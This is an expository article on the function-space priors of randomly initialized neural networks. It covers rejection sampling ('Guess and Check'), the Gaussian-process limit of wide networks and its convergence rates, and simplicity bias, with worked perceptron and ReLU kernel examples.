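# Function-space priors of wide neural networks and how gradient descent reaches them

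## Random weights as a distribution over functions

The function-space prior of a neural network is the probability distribution over functions produced by choosing its weights at random. Researchers study it because training nearly always starts from random weights, and a network with random weights is much more likely to compute some functions than others. If this bias is strong enough, it could explain much of how trained networks behave on data outside their training set. The rival explanation is that gradient descent, the training procedure, itself favors functions that generalize well.

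### Networks and training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. In the simplest type, the fully connected network, the input is a list of numbers, such as the 784 grey values of a 28-by-28-pixel image, and a series of layers transforms it. Each layer consists of units, and the number of units is the layer's width. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, writes the first layer as z⁽¹⁾ = W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾ and each later one as z⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾σ(z⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) + b⁽ˡ⁾, where the matrix W holds a layer's weights, the vector b holds its biases, and σ is the non-linear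 function. The last z is the output. Below, "weights" includes biases unless the difference matters.

Before training, the weights get random values, usually from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard recipe, in which a weight that multiplies the output of a layer of width n has a variance proportional to 1/n. Dividing the variance by n stops the sum over n units from growing as the layer gets wider.

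Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the outputs on the training examples are from the correct answers. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the commonly used version, computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

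A network that does well on its training data generalizes if it also does well on unseen test data, and overfits if it does not. Classical learning theory gives good reason to expect overfitting, because networks often have many more weights than training examples. One small digit classifier in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) has 75,958 weights, for training sets of at most 600 images. Such networks can memorize their training data. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a network fit a collection of photographs perfectly, whether the labels were true or random. Many weight settings fit the true labels, yet training somehow ends at one that also works on new photographs.

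The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the common belief that gradient-based training has an implicit bias, a tendency towards solutions that generalize even though the loss does not explicitly favor them. Chiang et al. (2023) argued in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* that generalization does not require this bias. Their idea, now known as the volume hypothesis, is that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize well occupy most of the volume.

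### Many weights, one function

Each setting of the weights determines one function, but many settings can give the same function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output), along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged for every input. A layer of 100 units can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. In a ReLU classifier without biases, multiplying all the weights of a layer by the same positive number scales the outputs but doesn't change the predicted class. Bahri and colleagues give this redundancy as a reason to work with functions rather than weights.

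A uniform draw of weights gives an uneven distribution over functions because some functions are produced by many more weight settings than others. If every function were produced by the same number of settings, the draw would also be uniform over functions, however large that number was. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a counting argument for why the numbers differ.

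A network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units, one output and no biases has 1,100 weights. Suppose each weight can take one of Q values, including zero, and some function needs only 2 hidden units. The network can reproduce this function by copying the 20 incoming and 2 outgoing weights of those units and setting the outgoing weights of the other 98 units to zero. This fixes 120 weights. The remaining 980 feed units that contribute nothing to the output, so they can take any values. At least a fraction Q⁻¹²⁰ of all weight settings therefore produce the function. For a function that needs 50 hidden units, the same method fixes 600 weights and gives a lower bound of only Q⁻⁶⁰⁰. Because both figures are lower bounds, they don't prove that the simpler function is more probable, but they do show that the extra copies come from the free weights feeding unused units.

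The effect depends on how the weights encode functions. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with functions described by strings of bits, where any bits after the first "END" marker are ignored. If the strings have a fixed length, the bits after the marker can take any value, so a function with a short description corresponds to many strings. If only strings that end at the marker are allowed, and each function has a single description, short descriptions lose this advantage and sampling strings uniformly also samples functions uniformly.

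If θ is the randomly drawn weights and f_θ is the function they produce, the prior probability of a function f is P(f) = Pr(f_θ = f). This definition works directly when there are finitely many possible functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) studies functions from n bits to one bit, of which there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ (more than four billion for n = 5). With real-valued outputs, one looks instead at the joint distribution of the outputs on a finite list of inputs, which for very wide networks is given by a Gaussian process with a known formula.

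### A perceptron with two weights

For a small enough network, the whole prior can be calculated by hand. A perceptron is a single unit that outputs the sign of w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose w₁ and w₂ are drawn independently from the same zero-mean Gaussian. The inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) are then labeled by the signs of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂, respectively.

Only the direction of the vector w affects these signs, and every direction is equally likely, so the probability of a label pattern is the fraction of the circle that produces it. Of the eight sign patterns, ++− and −−+ never occur, because two numbers with the same sign have a sum with that sign. Both weights are positive on one quarter of the circle and negative on another, so +++ and −−− each have probability 1/4. On the other two quarters, the weights have opposite signs, and the one with the larger absolute value determines the third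 label. This splits each quarter in half, so +−+, +−−, −++ and −+− each have probability 1/8.

Now suppose the training set is a single example: the input (1,0) has the label +. Throw away every weight vector that disagrees. Half the circle is left, made up of +++ with 1/4 of the original probability and +−+ and +−− with 1/8 each. The probability that the third label is + is now

(1/4 + 1/8) / (1/2) = 3/4.

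For this perceptron with random weights, two inputs at an angle θ share a label with probability 1 − θ/π. The input (1,1) lies 45 degrees from the training input, so conditioning on the training example raises the probability that (1,1) has the example's label from 1/2 to 3/4. This gives a better-than-even prediction for an input outside the training set without computing a gradient or adjusting a weight. The input (0,1) lies 90 degrees from the training input, so the probability for (0,1) stays at 1/2.

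Some of the gain comes just from two patterns being impossible. If all eight patterns were equally likely, the probability for the third label would stay at 1/2 whatever the first label was. If the six possible patterns were equally likely, it would rise to 2/3. The rest of the increase, to 3/4, comes from the prior being uneven.

### Guess and Check

Nobody can read the angles off a diagram for a network with thousands of weights, but a procedure that Chiang et al. call Guess and Check serves the same purpose. It draws all the weights at random and runs the network on the training set. If the network classifies every example correctly, the procedure keeps it; otherwise, it discards the network and draws again.

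The network that survives is an exact draw from the conditioned prior, which is the function-space prior restricted to functions that fit the training data. Let p be the probability that a random network fits the training set, and let f be a function that fits it. The procedure stops at draw t with the function f if the first t − 1 draws fail and the next one produces f. This has probability (1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹ P(f). Summing over all t gives P(f)/p, which is the probability of f given that the network fits. This result holds exactly at any width. Statisticians call the method rejection sampling.

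When the outputs are real numbers rather than labels, the match to the targets has to be approximate, because a continuous random output hits an exact value with probability zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, accept any network whose outputs come within a tolerance τ of the targets, and mention 10⁻⁶ as a typical value.

The expected number of draws per accepted network is 1/p, which is only two for the perceptron above but can be impractically large. As a comparison, Peleg and Hein use a function that labels inputs by coin flips, which matches n binary labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ. At that probability, 32 training images, the most they used, would take over four billion draws per accepted network. With ten classes and 600 images, it would take 10⁶⁰⁰.

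A random network can be less likely than a series of coin flips to match the labels of a small training set, because many random networks give nearly the same answer to every input. On a large enough training set it must be more likely to match them, provided that the network can represent the true function. The true function always passes the check, so p can never fall below that function's own prior probability, however many examples one adds. This limits the number of draws needed, but the limit is too large to be useful. In the 100-unit network above, with four possible values per weight, the limit for the two-unit function is 4¹²⁰ draws, or about 10⁷².

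Experiments with Guess and Check are therefore tiny. Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, cut their training set to five images of handwritten digits to make the sampling feasible, and Peleg and Hein used only two-class tasks. Pakman and colleagues wanted ten classes and hundreds of images, so they replaced Guess and Check with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics that estimates what share of the weight settings has each combination of training and test accuracy. Others prove theorems about a procedure they never expect to run at scale, as in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025). Madhow and Wang also say that their random learner is infeasible to implement.

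### What it would mean for gradient descent to agree

Gradient descent fits the same data in a manageable number of steps. It also produces a distribution over functions, because different random initializations can lead to different trained networks. The question is whether this distribution equals the conditioned prior and, if not, how much they differ.

The perceptron shows that they can differ. Suppose w₁ and w₂ start as Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and are trained on the one example by gradient descent on the squared error (w₁ − 1)². The gradient has no component along w₂, so w₂ keeps its random starting value while w₁ converges to 1. The third label is then + whenever w₂ is greater than −1, which has probability 0.84 instead of 3/4.

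| Labels of (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Random weights | Conditioned on the first label being + | Gradient descent on the first label |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| + − + | 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| + − − | 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| − − − | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| − + + | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| − + − | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

The size of the gap depends on the scale of the starting weights and on the loss, neither of which affects conditioning. If the starting weights have standard deviation 10, gradient descent labels the third input + with probability 0.54; if they have standard deviation 0.1, it does so practically always. Conditioning gives 3/4 at every scale. The two distributions happen to coincide on these three inputs at a standard deviation of about 1.48. Under the logistic loss, a common choice for classification, w₁ keeps growing for as long as training continues, and the probability tends to 1.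 Peleg and Hein point out that in ReLU networks, too, the scale of a layer's starting weights changes the outcome of SGD but not that of Guess and Check.

The claim that the two procedures "agree" can mean three things. The strictest is that they produce the same distribution over functions, so every function has the same probability under both. No test on the finished networks could then tell the procedures apart, no matter how many networks were trained. The last two columns of the table would have to match in every row, and they do not. The total variation distance measures the discrepancy as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Here it is 0.09, and the event is a + on the third input.

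A looser claim is that the same functions are the most probable under conditioning and gradient descent, even if their exact frequencies differ. In the table, +++ ranks first in both columns. The agreement is worse further down, since +−+ and +−− tie under conditioning while gradient descent produces +−+ about twice as often as +−−.

The weakest claim is that both procedures have the same average test accuracy. If the only test input is (0,1), both score 50% in this example although their distributions over functions differ, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that the distributions are the same. If +++ is the true labelling and both remaining inputs are in the test set, conditioning scores 62.5% and gradient descent about 67%, although their most probable function is the same. Equal accuracy is by far the easiest of the three claims to check, because a modest sample of networks is enough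 to estimate an average, whereas on any realistic problem most individual functions are so improbable that they never appear twice in a sample.

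## The Gaussian-process limit of a random network

The joint distribution of a random network's outputs on a list of inputs rarely has a simple formula at ordinary widths, but it approaches a multivariate Gaussian as the hidden layers get wider. The architecture and the weight variances determine the Gaussian's covariances. In this limit, the conditioned prior also has a formula, and computing it takes linear algebra instead of billions of random draws.

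### Gaussian processes and conditioning

A Gaussian process is a random function f whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its distribution is determined by its mean function, which gives the expected value of f(x), and its kernel κ(x,x'), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x'). The mean is zero for the networks below, because an output weight is as likely to be positive as negative, so only the kernel matters.

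Suppose that an observer learns that f(x) = y and wants to predict f(x'). Subtracting from f(x') the part that is proportional to f(x) leaves

r = f(x') − [κ(x,x') / κ(x,x)] f(x).

The remainder r has zero covariance with f(x), and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. Observing f(x) = y therefore doesn't change the distribution of r, so the prediction at x' is Gaussian, with mean κ(x,x')y/κ(x,x) and variance κ(x',x') − κ(x,x')²/κ(x,x).

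The same subtraction works for N training inputs. Let K be the N-by-N matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, y the list of targets, and k the list of kernel values between the training inputs and a new input x\*. Given the data, f(x\*) is Gaussian with

mean = kᵀK⁻¹y

variance = κ(x\*,x\*) − kᵀK⁻¹k.

Adding σ² to each diagonal entry of K accounts for independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² in the targets. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the targets. The posterior variance depends only on where the inputs lie, not on the targets.

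Class labels are harder to condition on because each label gives only the sign of f(x). Conditioning on signs truncates the Gaussian, so the resulting distribution is not Gaussian, and with more than a few examples it generally has to be approximated numerically.

### One wide hidden layer

Radford Neal derived the limit for networks with one hidden layer in 1994. Such a network computes

f(x) = b + Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

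where the sum runs over n hidden units and φ is the non-linear function. The weights and biases are independent with mean zero, every unit has the same distribution of weights, and each output weight vᵢ has variance σᵥ²/n.

At a single input, the output is a sum of n independent terms with the same distribution. Each term has variance proportional to 1/n, so the variance of the sum stays fixed as n grows. By the central limit theorem, the sum approaches a Gaussian. For several inputs, each unit contributes a vector with one entry per input. The entries within a vector are dependent because they share the weights wᵢ, but vectors from different units are independent. By the multivariate central limit theorem, the outputs are therefore jointly Gaussian in the limit.

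To find the covariance, multiply the sums for x and x' and take the average. Products of terms from different units average to zero because their output weights are independent with mean zero. If σ_b² is the variance of the output bias, the products within each unit leave

κ(x,x') = σ_b² + σᵥ² E[φ(w·x + b₁) φ(w·x' + b₁)],

where w and b₁ are the random weights and bias of one hidden unit. This is the NNGP kernel, short for neural network Gaussian process.

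The argument holds for any finite list of inputs, and marginalizing out the output at one input gives the distribution for the list without it. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) point out in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* that this consistency lets us use the Kolmogorov extension theorem to combine all the finite-dimensional Gaussians into one Gaussian process.

Scaling the weight variance by 1/n keeps the output variance from growing with the width. With a stronger scaling, such as 1/n², everything except the output bias would vanish in the limit. The variances also have to be finite. Neal's result, as *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) restates it, assumes a bounded φ, which excludes the ReLU. The more general theorem in *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (2026) needs only a finite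 variance for each unit's output, so it includes the ReLU, and the weights don't have to be Gaussian.

### Two inputs at 60 degrees

Take a ReLU network without biases,

f(x) = √(2/n) Σ vᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x),

where every vᵢ and every entry of wᵢ is an independent standard Gaussian. The factor √(2/n) in front of the sum has the same effect as output weights of variance 2/n. The kernel is therefore

κ(x,x') = 2 E[max(0, w·x) max(0, w·x')].

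Let x and x' have length 1 and an angle θ between them. Only the part of w that lies in the plane of x and x' affects the two products. Its direction is uniform on the circle, as in the perceptron example, and its squared length R² averages 2. If its direction makes an angle ψ with x, the product inside the expectation is R² cos ψ cos(ψ − θ) when both cosines are positive, and zero otherwise. Both are positive on an arc of length π − θ. Integrating over that arc gives the arccosine kernel,

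κ(x,x') = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

At θ = 0 this is 1, so κ(x,x) = κ(x',x') = 1. At 60 degrees it is (0.866 + 1.047)/π = 0.609.

Given an observed value y at x, the limiting process at x' has mean 0.609y and variance 1 − 0.609² = 0.629. Observing y = 1 raises the probability of a positive output at x' from 0.5 to 0.78. The standard deviation falls only from 1 to 0.79, because the single observation is 60 degrees from x'.

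The variance of 1 and the covariance of 0.609 are exact at every width, but the shape of the distribution changes with n. With one hidden unit, the output at x is exactly zero half of the time, because the ReLU is off. With n units, the output is exactly zero with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The fourth moment of f(x) is 3 + 15/n, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian.

### Several outputs from one hidden layer

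A classifier for ten digits has ten outputs, often called heads, computed from the same hidden units. In the infinite-width limit, the heads are independent even though they share these random features.

Add a second head g to the example, with its own output weights uᵢ:

g(x) = √(2/n) Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x).

The covariance of f(x) and g(x') is zero at any width, because uᵢ and vⱼ are independent with mean zero. In the limit the two heads are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance makes them independent.

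At finite width they are uncorrelated but still dependent. Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, use the fact that once the hidden weights are fixed, the heads are exactly Gaussian and exactly independent, with the same covariance matrix. In the example, the variance of each head at x given the hidden weights is

A = (2/n) Σ max(0, wᵢ·x)².

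Across random hidden layers, A has mean 1 and variance 5/n. An unusually large A tends to make the outputs of both heads large in absolute value, so their squares have covariance 5/n. The correlation between the squares is 5/(2n + 15), which is 0.29 for a single hidden unit and 0.023 for a hundred. As the width grows, A converges to 1, so in the limit the heads no longer share a random quantity.

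If the likelihood treats the outputs separately, as squared error does, training data for one output carry no information about another. In this limit, a network that learns two tasks with shared hidden layers would therefore gain nothing from the sharing. In classification, the softmax turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to one, so each label depends on all the outputs. Outputs that are independent under the prior can therefore become dependent after conditioning on the labels.

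### Deeper networks

The independence of heads also opens the way to deeper networks. Before the non-linearity, the units of a second hidden layer are simply the heads of a one-hidden-layer network. In the limit they are independent Gaussian processes with the same kernel, so the central limit theorem applies again to the sum over them. Repeating the step gives a recursion. Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, write it for bias variance C_b, weight variance C_W divided by the width of the previous layer, and n₀ input numbers:

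κ⁽¹⁾(x,x') = C_b + C_W (x·x')/n₀

κ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x,x') = C_b + C_W E[φ(u) φ(u')].

Here u and u' are zero-mean Gaussians with variances κ⁽ˡ⁾(x,x) and κ⁽ˡ⁾(x',x') and covariance κ⁽ˡ⁾(x,x'). The weights of layer l enter only through this two-dimensional average. In the ReLU example, a second hidden layer with the same scaling raises the covariance of the two outputs from 0.609 to 0.684, and a third raises it to 0.738, while the variances stay at 1.

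Cho and Saul published the recursion for ReLU-type units in 2009, before there was a valid proof of it. Matthews and colleagues explain that Cho and Saul's argument was wrong because it fed the output of a feature map back into the same map, although the dimensions need not match.

The argument by repeated central limits is incomplete because, at any finite width, the units of the second layer are neither exactly Gaussian nor exactly independent, and the errors might accumulate from layer to layer. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) avoids this problem by sending the width of the first layer to infinity, then the second, and so on. Real networks have layers of comparable width, so Matthews and colleagues let all the widths grow together, possibly at different rates. Renumbering the units of a layer doesn't change their joint distribution, which lets them use a version of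 the central limit theorem that doesn't need independence. Their theorem requires independent Gaussian weights with the usual scaling and a continuous φ that grows at most linearly, such as the ReLU or the sigmoid.

The theorem holds for a fixed depth and a fixed set of inputs as the widths grow, so it doesn't apply to a network whose depth or training set grows with its width.

The Gaussian-process limit requires every hidden layer to become wide. If one layer keeps two units while the others grow, the values of those two units remain random functions of the input, and the layers above apply another random function to them. The result is a composition of Gaussian processes, which is usually not a Gaussian process. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) studies this case. Without such a bottleneck, the limit extends beyond fully connected networks. *Quantitative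 Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (2026) describes tensor programs, a general algebraic framework that yields the limit for essentially any standard architecture.

### From the prior to the posterior

Convergence of the prior doesn't imply convergence of the conditioned prior. Convergence in distribution only guarantees that the average of every bounded continuous function of the outputs approaches its value under the limiting distribution. It gives little control over very rare events, and conditioning can restrict the distribution to such an event.

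For each n, we can alter the limiting Gaussian process from the two-input example so that f(x') equals 100 whenever f(x) is within 1/n of a fixed target y. The probability of this approaches zero as n grows, so the altered processes converge to the original one. Yet conditioning on f(x) = y gives f(x') = 100 for every n, whereas the original process gives a Gaussian with mean 0.609y. Random networks don't behave like this, but convergence of the prior alone doesn't rule it out.

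*Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions on the likelihood, the network's posterior converges to the posterior of the limiting Gaussian process as width grows. The likelihood weights each network by how well its training outputs match the targets. For real-valued targets with Gaussian noise of variance σ², this weight is exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of squared errors. The likelihood must depend on the network's parameters only through the training outputs, and it must be bounded, continuous and the same function at every width. Its average under the limiting prior must also be positive. The likelihoods for Gaussian noise and softmax classification both meet these conditions.

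The proof is short. Let h be any bounded continuous function of f, and let X be the training inputs. Bayes' rule gives the posterior average of h at width n as a ratio of two averages over the prior:

Eₙ[h(f) | data] = Eₙ[h(f) ℓ(f(X))] / Eₙ[ℓ(f(X))].

The denominator is the prior average of a bounded continuous function, so it converges when the prior does. The numerator converges for the same reason, since the product of h and ℓ is also bounded and continuous. Because the limit of the denominator is positive, the ratio converges to the posterior average under the limiting process. This holds even if that process is not Gaussian. For posterior means and variances to converge, the corresponding averages under the prior must also converge, because f(x) and its square are unbounded.

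In the artificial example, a likelihood with a fixed noise level gives weight to a range of values around y. The altered strip has width 2/n, so its share of that range shrinks to zero as n grows, and its influence disappears.

Guess and Check falls outside the theorem because its rule jumps from rejection to acceptance instead of changing continuously. The proof still works if the limiting process has a positive probability of passing the check and zero probability of landing exactly on the jump. The second condition holds for correct signs and for a fixed tolerance τ whenever the limiting outputs have positive variance. The conditioned prior of wide networks is then the Gaussian process restricted to functions that pass.

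Hron and colleagues tested the result by exact rejection sampling on a small dataset. They used networks with three hidden layers and noise variance σ² = 0.01, drew all the weights from the prior, and accepted each draw with probability exp(−S/2σ²). Unlike Markov chain methods, rejection sampling doesn't require checking for convergence.

| Width of hidden layers | Networks drawn | Networks accepted |
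|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000,000 | 3,187 |
| 10 | 2,000,000 | 6,796 |
| 100 | 2,000,000 | 8,348 |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 8,596 |

The researchers compared the accepted networks with the Gaussian process formulas at 100 test points. As width increased, the networks' means and covariances approached those of the NNGP posterior until the predictions became indistinguishable. The networks' predictions stayed clearly different from those of the tangent kernel, which describes wide networks after gradient descent.

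The same paper also shows that, as width grows, the posterior over any fixed, finite set of weights, excluding the output bias, converges to the same limit as the prior. The data alter the function substantially, but the distribution of each weight hardly changes because a great many weights share the adjustment. Hron and colleagues caution that one can infer little from this limit about the weights of any particular finite network.

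### How fast the limit arrives

Random networks with Gaussian weights approach their Gaussian limit faster than the 1/√n rate usual in the central limit theorem, and the two-input example shows why. Given the hidden weights, f(x) is exactly Gaussian with variance A, which typically differs from 1 by about √(5/n), or 22% at width 100. A is above 1 for some draws of the hidden weights and below 1 for others, so most of the effect cancels in the average over all draws. The remaining error is proportional to the variance of A, which is 5/n. For large n, the total variation distance between f(x) and a standard Gaussian is about 0.88/n, or a little under 0.01 at width 100.

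General theorems took a few years to reach this rate. Basteri and Trevisan (2022), in *Quantitative Gaussian Approximation of Randomly Initialized Deep Neural Networks*, bounded the error for deep networks in the quadratic Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square gap between draws from two distributions when the draws are paired as closely as possible. Favaro and colleagues then proved the 1/n rate for one input, with a matching lower bound, and conjectured it for several. Trevisan (2023), in *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights*, proved it for several inputs in Wasserstein distance, and Celli and Peccati proved it in total variation. Most recently, Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, studied the whole function instead of a list of outputs.

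| Outputs compared | Distance | Main conditions besides Gaussian weights | Error at width n | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | Total variation | Any fixed depth | 1/n, cannot be improved | Favaro and colleagues |
| Finite list | Wasserstein | φ has bounded slope | 1/√n | Basteri and Trevisan |
| Finite list | Wasserstein | φ has bounded slope, invertible kernel matrices | 1/n | Trevisan |
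| Finite list | Total variation | Invertible kernel matrices | 1/n | Celli and Peccati |
| Whole function | Wasserstein | Smooth φ or ReLU | n^(−1/8) | Favaro and colleagues |
| Whole function | Wasserstein, largest gap over all inputs | One hidden layer, polynomial φ | 1/√n | Wiederhold and colleagues |

Invertibility is a mild requirement. According to Celli and Peccati, it holds for any continuous, non-polynomial φ whenever the inputs are distinct and the network has random biases.

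The constants in these rates depend on the inputs. Wiederhold and colleagues worked out how the constant in Basteri and Trevisan's bound grows with the number of inputs N. For polynomial φ it is at most of order √N, so the bound on the total error is of order √(N/n), and the width has to grow at least as fast as the dataset for the bound to be informative. The error per input stays of order 1/√n however many inputs one adds, which allowed them to pass from finite lists of inputs to whole functions.

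The known bounds are weaker for non-Gaussian weights. *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) credits Hanin with the first proof that networks with these weights have the same limit, and adds explicit Wasserstein bounds. The bound in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) allows the layer widths to grow at arbitrary relative rates. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) also covers non-Gaussian weights with a finite fourth moment.

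Celli and Peccati extended the 1/n rate to the posterior for bounded continuous likelihoods, but the constant grows as the data become less probable under the prior. For Guess and Check, suppose that the network and the Gaussian process differ by at most δ in total variation on the training and test outputs together, and that the Gaussian process passes the check with probability p. After conditioning on passing, their probabilities for any event differ by at most 2δ/p. If p is 2⁻³², the coin-flip probability for 32 binary labels, this bound is below 1 only if δ is below about 10⁻¹⁰. Even at the single-input rate of 0.88/n, that requires a width of several billion. This is a worst case, in which nearly all of the discrepancy is among the few networks that pass, as in the artificial example with the value 100.

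Measurements at practical widths are more encouraging. Matthews and colleagues passed 10 random inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks and compared the outputs with draws from the limiting process. The discrepancy fell with width at every depth they tried, although deeper networks needed more width to come equally close. They then compared the network and Gaussian-process posteriors on six small datasets, using networks with three hidden layers of only 50 units each. For one dataset of 100 points, sampling the network posterior took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process took a few seconds. The two posteriors agreed closely on five of the datasets. On the sixth, which had 100 training examples of yacht hulls described by six attributes each, the finite networks' predictions were clearly different and, on average, better.

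## Which functions random networks favour

In the two-weight perceptron, the labelings +++ and −−− were twice as probable as any other. Larger networks favour some functions far more strongly, and the functions they produce most often tend to have short descriptions, a preference researchers call simplicity bias. This is surprising because most functions have no short description. A function from 7 bits to one bit is a list of 128 output bits, and any compression scheme can shorten at most one in a thousand of these lists by more than 10 bits. A learner that picked functions uniformly at random would almost always pick an incompressible one.

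### Counting functions in a small network

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured the bias in a network small enough for the same function to turn up repeatedly. It has 7 binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output, and it can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew random weights up to 10¹⁰ times and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample could resolve. Switching between Gaussian and uniform weights, or changing the variance, had very little effect on the overall frequency curve.

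To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and applied a Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm. The algorithm reads the string and cuts off a new "word" each time it reaches a stretch that has not occurred before. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward pass, multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7. A constant function has complexity 7 by convention. A function that copies its last input gives 010101…, which splits into three words (0, 1 and the rest), so its complexity is 21.

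In a sample of 10⁸ draws, every high-probability function had low complexity. Counting is infeasible for larger networks, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used the Gaussian process to estimate the probabilities for a four-layer convolutional network (a type designed for images) labeling 1,000 photographs. They found a similar relation, using a different measure of complexity.

### Why probable functions have short descriptions

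The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) used K(x) to bound the probability P(x) that a map produces x from a random input. For a neural network, the input is a setting of the weights and the output is the function the network computes.

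Suppose that a program already contains the map and the number of possible inputs. It can run the map on every input and tabulate how often each output occurs. A standard code then assigns each output a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so frequent outputs get short codewords. The codeword and the program together specify x, which means that the complexity of x, given the map, is at most −log₂ P(x) plus a constant. Rearranging gives

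P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | map) + constant).

If the map itself is simple, knowing it saves little when describing x, and K(x | map) is close to K(x). Network architectures meet this condition, since describing one takes far fewer bits than listing the outputs of a typical function on many inputs. K is uncomputable, so in practice researchers replace it with an estimate K̃ from a compression algorithm and write

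P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the ceiling about a thousandfold.

The exact inequality is a theorem, but the practical version is an approximation that also requires the map to be nonlinear, to have many more inputs than outputs, and not to produce mainly strings that look random but have short programs. Even under these conditions, satisfying the bound doesn't prove that a network is biased. A map that produced every function equally often would also satisfy it, because the upper bound never falls below roughly the average probability. The inequality also gives no lower bound on the probability of a simple function.

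### Large volume and simplicity are different claims

The term "simplicity bias" is often used for two different claims. The bound supports the claim that every function with a large volume, meaning a large share of the weight settings, is simple. It doesn't follow that every simple function has a large volume.

The second claim does hold when the map is a universal computer running random programs. The shortest program for x is one of the possible inputs, and a random draw hits it with probability 2^(−K(x)). A network of fixed architecture can't run arbitrary programs, so the claim is not guaranteed to hold for it. The perceptron is an extreme example because it cannot compute the parity of two bits (whether the number of ones is odd), so this very simple function has zero volume.

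Symmetry gives another counterexample, this time for fully connected networks of any width or depth. Take images of 784 black or white pixels, and let f indicate whether the first 392 pixels contain more white ones than the last 392. Random initialization draws the weights of all pixels from the same distribution, so reordering the pixels doesn't change a function's probability. Any other way of splitting the pixels into two halves therefore gives a different function with exactly the same probability as f. There are about 3 × 10²³⁴ choices for the first half, so the probability of f is below 10⁻²³⁴. Yet a program for f takes one line, while most of the other functions need a program of several hundred bits just to list their pixels.

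Simple functions with little volume seem to be common, and *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* even treats an abundance of them as a sign of simplicity bias. But they cannot take up much of the total volume, because outputs far below the ceiling come from unusually simple inputs and most inputs are complex, according to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*. A function drawn by choosing random weights therefore usually lies fairly close to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, whereas one picked uniformly from all functions usually does not.

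### The preference in kernel terms

For wide networks, the NNGP kernel κ gives the same preference in a form that can be calculated. An eigenfunction of κ is a function φ for which averaging κ(x,x')φ(x') over all inputs x' gives λφ(x), where the number λ is the eigenvalue. A draw from the Gaussian process is a sum of eigenfunctions,

f(x) = Σ √λᵢ zᵢ φᵢ(x),

with independent standard Gaussian coefficients zᵢ. Each eigenvalue is therefore the variance that its eigenfunction contributes to the prior. Usually the large eigenvalues belong to smooth or slowly varying functions.

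One example is a network that takes seven-bit inputs, with each bit coded as −1 or +1, and has one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units whose biases have the same variance as their incoming weights. The biases act like an eighth bit that always equals 1, so two inputs that differ in d bits lie at an angle with cosine 1 − d/4. The arccosine kernel then gives a covariance of 0.79 for inputs that differ in one bit and 0.04 for inputs that differ in all seven. Because the kernel depends only on d, its eigenfunctions are the products of subsets of the bits. A product of k bits is their parity, up to a sign.

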